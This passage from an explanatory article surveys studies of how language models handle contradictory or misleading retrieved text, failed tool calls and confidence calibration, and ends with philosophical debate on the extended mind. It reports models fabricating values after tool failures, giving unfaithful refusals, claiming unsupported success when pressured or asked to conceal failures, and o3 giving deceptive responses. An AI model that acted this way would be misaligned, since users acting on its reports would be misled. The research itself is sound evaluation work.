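The studies also differed in what they counted as success. Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to follow the passage, so they counted keeping "Germany" as an error, whereas ClashEval counted following a false document as an error. Yet the standard ClashEval prompt included an instruction to use the retrieved text to answer the question. GPT-4 followed the documents less when Wu and colleagues invited it to use its own judgment as well, so some of the 60.8% may reflect obedience to the prompt.

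Later models still give up many correct answers. When Yang, Song and colleagues altered live search results, plausible false answers displaced 56% of the correct ones. The older failure also persists. When Walters and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to check 49 outdated claims about athletes, it endorsed eight of them even with the current Wikipedia page in its prompt.

### True text that misleads

A true passage can still lead to a wrong answer. California's minimum wage was $10 an hour on January 1, 2016, but that fact doesn't help someone asking about January 1, 2015, when it was $9. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports a simpler example from a test of search engines. When asked for the capital of the country Georgia, Google's AI Overviews gave Atlanta, the capital of the US state.

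*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It used 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short texts and an answer option for insufficient information. One text gave the correct answer, another stated a true fact about a different time, place or entity, and the third made a false claim about the one in question. Both misleading texts supported the same wrong option, so their effects can be compared directly.

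Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions. On the questions that a model got right without any text, it switched to the wrong option this often:

| Misleading text | Alone | After the correct text | Before the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| False | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

Adding the correct text cut the error rate to 0.9% on average when the misleading text was true, but models still chose the wrong option on 21.0% of questions when it was false. This difference makes sense, because a fact about 2016 doesn't contradict a fact about 2015, so a model given both only has to match the dates. A false claim about 2015 does contradict the correct text, so the model has to choose between them.

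One model also raised the 29.3% average considerably. OLMo 2 13B switched 72.8% of the time, while the other five averaged 20.6%. Part of the effect may come from lucky guesses, since a model that guessed correctly had little knowledge to override. Wang and colleagues checked this on 200 questions by shuffling the answer options and keeping only the questions a model got right in all three orders. True but misleading text then changed about 18% of the answers, and false text changed 58%.

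Identifying the mismatch didn't always prevent a wrong answer. When asked separately whether the true but misleading text applied to the question, the models correctly answered no 62.4% of the time. In those cases, they still chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time when answering the question itself. The models didn't reason before answering, and a model that wrote out the dates first might well do better.

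### Contradictory pages about health

Real searches often return pages that contradict each other, at much greater length than a single sentence. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, assembled 920 pairs of such documents, averaging about 2,300 words each, for 81 yes-or-no health questions. One asks whether coffee can help with weight loss, and scientific evidence supports a yes. Models answered without a document, with one document, or with both:

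| Documents | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Meditron3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Correct | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Incorrect | 64.5% | 42.3% | 60.8% | 37.8% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 54.4% |

The correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so the scores without documents are only slightly better than a model would get by always answering "no". The prompts also told models to answer from the documents, so the results with an incorrect document may be worse than they would be in ordinary use.

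GPT-4o did better with two contradictory documents than with none, so it got useful information from them despite the conflict. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with any documents, even correct ones, than with none. But Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with extra medical training, gained almost 9 points from a correct document. Whether a search helps therefore depends partly on how well the model reads the documents it finds.

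Order also mattered for GPT-4o, which lost 13 points when the incorrect document came first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for earlier evidence. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised passages about different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the summary. However, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B leaned towards later passages in the 2023 experiments. Because a search engine puts the best match first, a model that favours early passages treats a close match as a sign of reliability.

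Even stronger models had difficulty picking out the true passage. Yang and colleagues found that on questions where some of the evidence was misinformation, GPT-5 answered 61.5% correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%.

Some disagreements between search results, however, have no single right answer. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), people labelled the conflicts among the top ten Google results for real queries. Their categories included complementary answers and differences of opinion, for which a good response would report both sides.

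### Wording and plausibility

The style a claim is written in can affect how readily a model believes it. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write over 10 million passages, most of them false, in six styles, including news reports, blogs and encyclopedia entries. Formal, objective writing misled models more on questions that needed one fact, while narrative, subjective writing misled them more on questions that needed several.

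They also showed models false passages and asked whether each was misinformation. On one-fact questions that a model could answer unaided, GPT-4o labelled 91% of the passages with a factual error as misinformation, and Llama 3 8B labelled 19%. These rates are hard to interpret because a model that labelled every passage as misinformation would score 100%. Qwen2.5 scored 73% with 3 billion parameters, 14% with 7 billion and 69% with 14 billion. These differences seem to reflect how readily each model applies the label more than how well it detects misinformation.

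In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by expressing the same false claims in 19 ways. For example, they presented "London is the capital of France" with a cited authority, as hearsay, and as a command to remember it. Across 18 models with up to about 30 billion parameters, appeals to authority, formal language and commands were among the most persuasive, while weakly worded claims and reports of someone else's belief were among the least.

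Some of this is sensible, since a claim that really comes from an almanac deserves more trust than one from a relative. But anyone can claim to be quoting an almanac, and a command to remember something is no evidence that it is true. The claims were phrased as a user's remarks, so the results may not carry over exactly to web pages. Planted pages can exploit the same weakness, and *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that fabricated evidence made even GPT-5 much worse at recognising false claims.

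### Conflicts that the user never hears about

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five frontier models mention it when a document contradicts what they know. The study used 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer.

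In a multiple-choice test that also included two older sets of conflicts, the models had to justify each answer in two to four sentences. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and GPT-5.4's did so most often. The psychology documents misled models most and prompted the fewest warnings.

The most common failure was silent adoption, where the model gave the document's wrong answer without showing any sign that it had noticed a problem. Sometimes, especially with Gemini and Qwen, the model pointed out the conflict but adopted the wrong answer anyway. Gemini and the two open models also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, and many chat interfaces hide the reasoning from the user by default.

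Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic writing tasks, from personal notes to official leaflets, based on the false documents. Models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Most also flagged conflicts about as often in low-stakes tasks as in high-stakes ones. The models had shown that they knew the right answers, so they still had a conflict to report, even if it was reasonable to give a plausible document more credence. Users are also least likely to catch plausible errors.

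A citation doesn't solve this. In the study of changed facts, Walters and colleagues checked the sources that models cited for their answers. The cited page contradicted the answer for 27 of the 33 citations in out-of-date answers, compared with 6 of the 694 in current ones.

### Weighing and reading the sources

A model could weight each page by its source's track record. Models don't yet do this well, since reliability labels barely changed how often they adopted altered search results.

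Opening the page is a more promising step. Across the seven configurations in the study of changed facts, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited an opened page. Weaker models opened fewer pages, which explains some of that gap. A more direct test put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. With the page in the prompt, it endorsed none. GPT-OSS-20B's endorsements fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50.

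A long page can also push the question far back in the context. Walters and colleagues asked models to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. When they repeated the full question after each opened page, the models succeeded in 41 of the 157 cases they had previously failed.

### Seeking independent confirmation

A second source helps to the extent that it is independent of the first. In the example with a 20% prior, an independent second page raises the probability from 43% to 69%, while a copy of the first page adds nothing. So it is worth tracing a claim to its origin before counting the pages that repeat it.

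Peng and colleagues' method collects information about a passage's main subject from external sources, uses it to write a reference text, and compares the passage with that text. The share of misinformation detected rose by 6.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-14B and 20.6 points for Gemma 2 9B.

More passages can also reduce overreliance on a bad one. Wu and colleagues found that when only GPT-4o's own answer was right, it adopted the false answer 58% of the time if given one document and 38% if given five. But with five documents it also used a correct one slightly less often, 87% of the time instead of 90%.

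### Answering before reading

Once a model has read a document, it is hard to tell what it would have answered without it. ClashEval therefore had models answer with and without the document, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the words of each answer. Models assign high probabilities to almost anything they have just read, so the best version of the method ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, with or without a document, and kept the answer with the higher rank.

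This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on a test that gave equal weight to conflicts where only the model was right and conflicts where only the document was right. The share of answers that wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while the share that wrongly kept the model's own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

The benefit depends on how often the document is at fault. Let $w$ be the share of these conflicts in which the document is wrong. Doubling the changes, because each kind of conflict made up half of the test, gives a gain in accuracy of roughly

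$$39.4\,w - 12.8\,(1-w)$$

percentage points, which is positive only when $w$ is above about 25%. For good medical references, the method could easily do more harm than good. It is also badly suited to facts that have changed, since a model can be very confident of an answer that was correct when its training ended. Comparing the two answers is still useful as a way to find conflicts, even if something else decides between them.

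### Declining to answer

When the retrieved text is irrelevant or contradictory, a model can answer "I don't know". Longpre and colleagues noticed that their models were often less confident when the text contradicted what the models had learned in training, so a confidence threshold could filter out some of the errors. They added that this only replaces wrong answers with no answers.

Wang and colleagues told models to answer only from text that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. When the text was true but misleading, this instruction reduced misled answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but it also raised abstentions from 12.2% to 77.9% and reduced correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0%. When the models had only the correct text, so that abstaining could never help, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

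Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-k$. Including the few answers that chose some other wrong option, the instruction avoided about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions and gave up about 50 right ones. It pays only if

$$16\,k > 50$$

so a wrong answer has to do about three times as much harm as a right one does good. That could easily be true of a drug dose, but it is hard to see how it would be true of a question about an old film. The test is also unusually hard on abstention, because it counts only questions that the models could already answer. On a fact that a model has never learned, declining to rely on the wrong page gives up much less.

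## Reporting failed calls and confidence

A model has to tell the user when it gets no usable result from a tool or decides not to rely on one. Most users see only the final answer, so they can't distinguish a number that a program computed from one that the model made up.

A rational report therefore includes the answer, whether a tool supplied it, and how confident the user should be in it. The model might tell the bank clerk that the probability of fraud is about 15%, that a program calculated this from the rates in the question, and how likely the program is to have calculated the right thing. If the model guessed the 15% after the program crashed, the clerk should check it before blocking a customer's card.

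Models that use a plausible false value from a tool rarely warn the user. A more basic test is whether they report that a tool returned nothing usable.

### A bank balance that never arrived

For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about 16 kinds of fictional records, such as bank accounts, flights and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that the model could get only from a tool. The software forced the model to call the tool, which then failed in one of eight ways. If the model tried again, it got the same unusable result.

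In one example, a user asks for an account balance, and the tool reports success but returns "#Zx!!" instead of a number. The researchers distinguished four kinds of response:

| Response | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned an unreadable value, so the balance isn't available |
| Unfaithful refusal | The model isn't able to access account balances |
| Hedged answer | The balance appears to be "#Zx!!", but this may be corrupted |
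| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is "#Zx!!" |

The refusal is unfaithful because the tool is for looking up balances. Sethi and colleagues counted fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest, whether or not anything like an intention to deceive caused them.

The main results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 688 questions where the tool's description covered the requested value. (On the other 336, the model could truthfully reply that the tool didn't provide it.) One prompt resembled those that companies use and told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. A neutral prompt left that instruction out. The shares of dishonest answers were:

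| What the tool returned | Company-style prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted text | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Data without the needed field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| No data | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| A response cut off too early | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| A timeout error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
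| All eight | 14.10% | 10.17% |

With the company-style prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers to the 172 questions where the tool returned an error. When the tool reported success but returned no usable value, 18.8% of the answers were dishonest. Nearly all of these were fabrications, and the model hardly ever hedged.

However, the label "fabrication" covers both inventing an answer and repeating whatever appears in its place. Telling a customer that their balance is "[REDACTED]" is unhelpful, but much less likely to mislead them than an invented $4,182.30. The two failures with the highest rates are the ones that give the model something to repeat, so outright invention may be considerably rarer than 14%.

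### Making the model declare a failure

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the company-style prompt requiring the model to write a line before its answer stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest answers fell from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). When the prompt told the model to verify the result but didn't require the line, the rate fell only to 6.54%.

The researchers think the line works by giving the model a permitted alternative to answering. They examined prompts from nine agent frameworks (software kits for building agents), and none specified what a model should do when a tool fails. But the new instruction also listed errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text as failures, so it may have worked partly by telling the model what to look for.

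The declaration is also useful to the scaffold, because a simple program can read it. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its response was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it left the declaration out, it fabricated an answer almost half the time.

Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, also fabricated more with the company-style prompt than with the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points. An instruction to verify the result reduced fabrication in all three. The researchers didn't test the status line on these models, so the evidence for its large effect comes only from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the experiment can't show how often the line would lead a model to reject a good result.

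### Error messages under pressure

Language models sometimes claim success even when a tool call has failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with visible tool failures, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. The models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of responses.

The models made these claims mostly in tasks where the user pressured them. In the three models tested first, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. It was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, but close to zero when the request was neutral. The neutral result agrees with that of Sethi and colleagues, who did not pressure the models.

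A general instruction to be transparent reduced false claims of success to 9.3%. Requiring a report with four headings (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced them to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. As in the other benchmark, every task involved a failure.

Training also affects whether models report failed calls. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes browsing tasks in which the company disabled the tools or made them return error codes. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive responses in 61% of these tasks, compared with 11% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had rewarded the newer model for admitting that it couldn't complete such tasks. The test closely resembled the training, so the improvement may be smaller for unfamiliar failures.

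### Empty results from real services

The failures in these benchmarks are artificial, but commercial services also fail without an error message. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a database of professionals for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The search term "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned none because the service didn't recognise it. The service reported success both times. A model that used the second term could easily conclude that no such people exist.

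The researchers gave 12 models ordinary search tasks and examined 94 runs that ended with an empty result. The models tried another search term in only 12% of these runs, and it never worked. In 41%, they told the user that there were no matches, and in 12% they invented a figure. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, although its search had returned nothing. Most responses included a hedge, but a user has even less information than the model about what went wrong.

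The most effective repair was to list the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description. Failures on the worst search field then fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Such a list helps the model choose a valid term and lets software reject an invalid one with an error message. The drop is hard to dismiss, although the agent tests covered only three services and the researchers are affiliated with the company that provided access to those services.

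### Loud and quiet faults in longer tasks

In longer tasks, a model has to notice a fault while it is working on something else. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking and file management. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong. Three types of fault were "loud", meaning they produced an error message. The "quiet" type returned a believable wrong value, such as a number changed by 20–60%.

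Kraishan measured how often the model treated the result as a problem, and how often the environment ended up in the same state as in a run without faults:

| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same final state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Models flagged 91.3% of loud faults overall and 58.8% of quiet ones. They also flagged 26.8% of fault-free results, so a flag without an error message is weak evidence of a fault. If one result in 100 has a quiet fault, a flag raises the probability of a fault only to about 2%.

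Two runs without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the models behave somewhat randomly. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values is based on the state of the environment, not on what the model told the user, so a model that told the user a wrong balance without changing the account could still count as having recovered.

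Reasoning didn't help overall. Kraishan compared reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was clearest for Qwen3. Kraishan judged noticing from what the models wrote, so a fault that a model spotted but didn't mention counted as missed, though for the user the two cases are much the same.

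An instruction to check every result had no effect on the two Claude models that received it. They noticed 60.6% of quiet faults without it and 59.6% with it. A similar warning had worked well in the broken-calculator experiment, where the models had only one answer to judge.

### What calibration measures

Even when a call succeeds, the model needs to report a confidence level that the user can act on. Its confidence is calibrated if its answers are right as often as that confidence implies. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right.

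Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It gives another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.50 - 0.50| = 0.09$$

A low error isn't enough. The model in the example is right 65% of the time overall, so it could reduce its error to zero by attaching "65%" to every answer. The user would then have no idea which answers to check. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, make this point and also measure how useful a confidence is for deciding whether to act. If a right action gains 1, a wrong action costs $k$ and doing nothing is worth 0, the model should act only when its confidence $p$ satisfies

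$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

When a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good, the threshold is 90%.

At that threshold, Llama 3 8B lost an average of 0.32 per tool call when it relied on the probabilities it had assigned to its own words. A better-calibrated baseline scored exactly zero, the same as never making a call. The researchers' method, which also uses signals from the model's intermediate layers, scored 0.024.

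### Search, code and overconfidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that search and code affected confidence in opposite directions. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools described in the prompt, and after training it to use them. The table gives its average confidence on questions that it got wrong under all three conditions:

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool in prompt | Trained with tool |
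|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Their explanation is that the two tools signal failure differently. An interpreter reports crashes and syntax errors, which gives the model evidence that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, and the model becomes more confident because it has searched, even when the pages don't support its answer.

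This is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. The tools were tested on different kinds of question, and confidence without tools was already about 10 points higher in mathematics, which left more room for it to fall. The measure also covers only wrong answers, so a model that became less confident about everything would seem to improve. Confidence of 87–89% is still far too high for answers that are all wrong. On AIME, the model trained with code got fewer than one question in five right and had a calibration error of about 0.69. An interpreter does not detect most formulation errors, so a program that runs smoothly can create the same false confidence as a page of search results.

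Search doesn't always make calibration worse. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested forecasting agents, found that search helped with economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful in politics and science. It also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

Larger models are overconfident too. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a Qwen search agent with 122 billion parameters was 77% confident halfway through its tasks but succeeded in only 31% of them. By the end its confidence had fallen to 65%, but its calibration error was still 0.34. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark, and a model with 9 billion parameters did so by 38.

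Such confidence can still help to rank answers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this use, and recommends treating the confidence as a probability only after correcting it against observed results. If answers given with 77% confidence have been right 31% of the time, the reported confidence should be about 31%.

### Training for honest confidence

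Xuan and colleagues' remedy is a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence $q$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much the model's stated confidence affects its reward. If they are equal, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true probability of being right. With both weights at 1 and a true probability of 70%, stating 70% gives an average reward of 1.19, while stating 100% gives 1.10.

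A right answer always scores at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. An earlier reward lacked this gap, so right and wrong answers both scored 0 if the model reported zero confidence. Training Qwen2.5-3B with that reward nearly eliminated its calibration error on Natural Questions, but accuracy was only 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after ordinary search training. The new reward raised accuracy to 45.5% and reduced the calibration error from 0.528 to 0.303. On SimpleQA Verified, whose questions weren't used in training, the error fell from 0.610 to 0.192.

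The reward helped less on hard mathematics, where the calibration error fell from about 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024 and 0.52 on AIME 2025. The researchers trained only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the reward would help a frontier model.

### Confidence in the whole chain

For an answer computed by code, the confidence should cover every step between the question and the answer. Suppose the model formulates this kind of problem correctly 85% of the time, and the program then returns the right result 99% of the time. Leaving aside wrong formulations that happen to give the right number,

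$$P(\text{answer right}) = 0.85 \times 0.99 \approx 0.84$$

The report should therefore give about 84% confidence. Reporting 99% would ignore the model's errors in formulating the problem, which are far more common than errors in the program. A perfect program would raise confidence only to 85%, whereas formulating 95% of problems correctly would raise it to 94%. If the calculation also depends on a figure from a web page, and that figure has a 90% chance of being right, confidence falls to about 76%.

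The 85% should come from the model's record on similar problems. That record was 38% on the benchmark of cause-and-effect questions, so even flawless software wouldn't justify confidence much above 38% there.

A program that runs without errors is only weak evidence that it was formulated correctly. Suppose 10% of wrongly formulated programs crash, compared with 2% of correctly formulated ones. By Bayes' rule, a clean run then raises the probability of a correct formulation from 85% to only 86%.

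A check of the formulation, such as a test with extreme inputs, can help more. If correct formulations always pass and half of the wrong ones fail, passing raises the probability that the formulation is correct from 85% to about 92%, and confidence in the answer from 84% to 91%. That can change whether the user should act. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, acting at 84% loses on average about 0.6 times the value of a success, while acting at 91% gains about 0.1 times that value. If the model had reported 99% from the start, it would have led the user to act without the check.

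## Judging whether the model or the whole system is rational

If a system (a model together with its tools and scaffold) reports a well-founded 91% confidence, a bank clerk can act on it without knowing how much the model and the interpreter each contributed. But a developer who wants to use the same model elsewhere, or to predict what happens when the interpreter fails, has to judge the model separately from the system.

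A model and the system that includes its tools can get opposite verdicts on the same norm. On the hard version of ProteinWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of a simulation and got the posterior badly wrong, but with a Python interpreter it came close to the right answer. The model failed the norm of Bayesian updating, while the system passed. The reverse happened when Yang, Song and colleagues altered an interpreter's output. The four OpenAI models could solve most of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet they adopted roughly half of the false values on those problems, so the system often failed the norm of valid calculation that the model alone usually met.

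### The case for crediting the system

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One example is the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second, while pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, instead of imagining the turn. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count as thinking outside it. By that rule, an interpreter that multiplies two numbers for a model does part of the system's reasoning.

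Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

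Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- The information is easy to get at.
- Otto automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook. (They are less sure that this one is necessary.)

Gertler separates the claim about processing, which would cover a calculator that someone always carries, from the more contentious claim about beliefs. A code interpreter falls under the claim about processing. It meets the conditions of use and access if the scaffold offers it in every conversation and the model uses it regularly. The closest match to Otto's notebook is a file in which the model stores its own conclusions for later. Web search is a weaker match because the model has never endorsed the pages it finds.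 Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions for most people.

### Does being connected make a tool part of the mind?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the argument by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call the mistake of treating a thing as part of whatever it is connected to the "coupling-constitution fallacy". A nerve, for example, is connected to the muscle it controls but isn't part of it.

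In their view, the nature of the process is what matters. Thinking involves states that have meaning in themselves, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only by social convention. They add that brains process information in distinctive ways, while tools work in so many different ways that no single science could cover them all.

Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single brain cell doesn't think either, yet we still count it as part of a system that does. The question is therefore whether the notebook belongs to a thinking system, and the conditions of availability and trust are meant to answer that. Clark also imagines Martians born with the ability to store images of printed text in their brains and read them later. The text has its meaning by convention, but most people would still call this memory.

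The brain-cell reply answers the pencil joke, but it doesn't prove that availability and trust are the right conditions. Adams and Aizawa's own criterion requires internal states that have meaning in themselves, which makes it hard to use to credit a language model but not its code interpreter. The model learned from human text, which has its meaning by convention, so showing that the model's states meet the criterion would take a further argument.

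We can apply the norms of rationality without settling whether the interpreter is part of a mind. Either way, the bank can check whether 15% follows from the fraud rates. The extended mind argument gives a good reason not to dismiss the system's success just because part of the work happened outside the model, but it doesn't show that the model would succeed without the tool.

### When trust lets errors in

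Under the condition of automatic endorsement, the system also accepts false results. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto, identical to Otto except that he once wrote in his notebook, by mistake, that the museum was on 51st Street. He walks to the wrong street, and on their account he believed all along that the museum was there. Counting the notebook as part of his mind therefore means counting its errors as his. Likewise, a system that gets credit for an interpreter's correct results should get the blame when it passes on a false one.

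In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark discusses a related objection by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that notebooks and databases exist in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so a sensible user checks them in a way nobody checks their own memory. Clark answers that Otto doesn't normally check his notebook, and that if he became suspicious and started to double-check his entries, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

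By Clark's criterion, the more carefully a model checks a tool, the less the tool counts as part of the model, even when checking is rational. The criterion still allows some checking, because Clark asks only for "more-or-less automatic" endorsement and thinks the right amount of checking depends on the normal level of risk. A model could accept an interpreter's results by default and still reject a probability of 1.54, much as people reject a memory that can't be right.

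But trust is a poor guide to which tools should count as part of the model. Clark excluded mobile access to Google because people don't automatically accept what they find there. Yet the models that Yang and colleagues tested accepted plausible false search results far more often than false numbers from code. If acceptance were the only test, web search would qualify more readily than the code interpreter, although it is less reliable.

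### The case for judging the model

In a system with a working interpreter, the model still decides whether to call it, what to compute and whether to accept the result. When the clerk's program leaves out how rare fraud is and returns 0.947, the interpreter has still run the program correctly.

Clark considers a similar argument from Keith Butler, who holds that the mind is wherever control lies, and that control lies inside the head. Clark objects that by this standard a person's mind might shrink to the frontal lobes and exclude their stored knowledge. This is a good objection to using control as the boundary of the mind, but it is weaker when the question is rationality, because norms of rationality apply to choices, and the model makes most of them.

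The psychologist Keith Stanovich's distinction between the "algorithmic mind" and the "reflective mind" is useful for describing what the tool adds. The algorithmic mind is measured by tests of computing power, such as intelligence tests, and the reflective mind by thinking dispositions (*Interview with Keith Stanovich*, 2009). In *Rationality and the reflective mind*, Stanovich writes that the reflective mind detects when to interrupt an automatic response, and the algorithmic mind then sustains the simulation of alternatives. People need both, because those who aren't willing to think analytically won't fully use their ability, and willingness can't make up for a lack of ability (*Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*).

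The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* gives correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks. Squared, these correlations mean that intelligence accounts for only about 4–12% of the variation. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* therefore treats rationality as the broader concept. However, *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) calls it an open question whether the two are empirically distinct.

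A calculator or interpreter adds computing power. Noticing that a program has left out the base rate, or that a result is impossible, is closer to what Stanovich calls reflection. Models can have computing power without reflection. Mistral, for example, never used a search engine that would have improved its answers.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models tasks from cognitive psychology and found that the models were irrational in different ways from humans. A division that fits human minds may therefore not fit models.

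Some of a system's reflection can also come from its scaffold. In the experiment by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, models seldom used optional checks but did much better when the software made them reconsider, so the habit of checking belonged to the system rather than the model.

### Is a coherent language model impossible?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), Goldstein argued that no amount of training can make a language model fully coherent, because choosing the most probable words is a different task from weighing probabilities.

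Suppose that A and B can't both happen, and that a model divides its confidence among three views of how likely they are:

| View | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. If someone asks how likely A is, the most probable reply is "30%", from view 1. In a separate conversation about B, it is "40%". But for "A or B" it is "30%", because views 2 and 3 agree on that figure and together have 60% of the model's confidence. The three replies are incoherent, since the probability of "A or B" should be 70%, the sum of the other two.

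This allows a Dutch book. At those prices, the model would pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A happens and $40 for the same bet on B, and would sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. It would then be $40 down, and any winnings on the first two bets would go to the buyer of the third.

A coherent reasoner would average the three views instead:

$$P(A) = 0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.21$$

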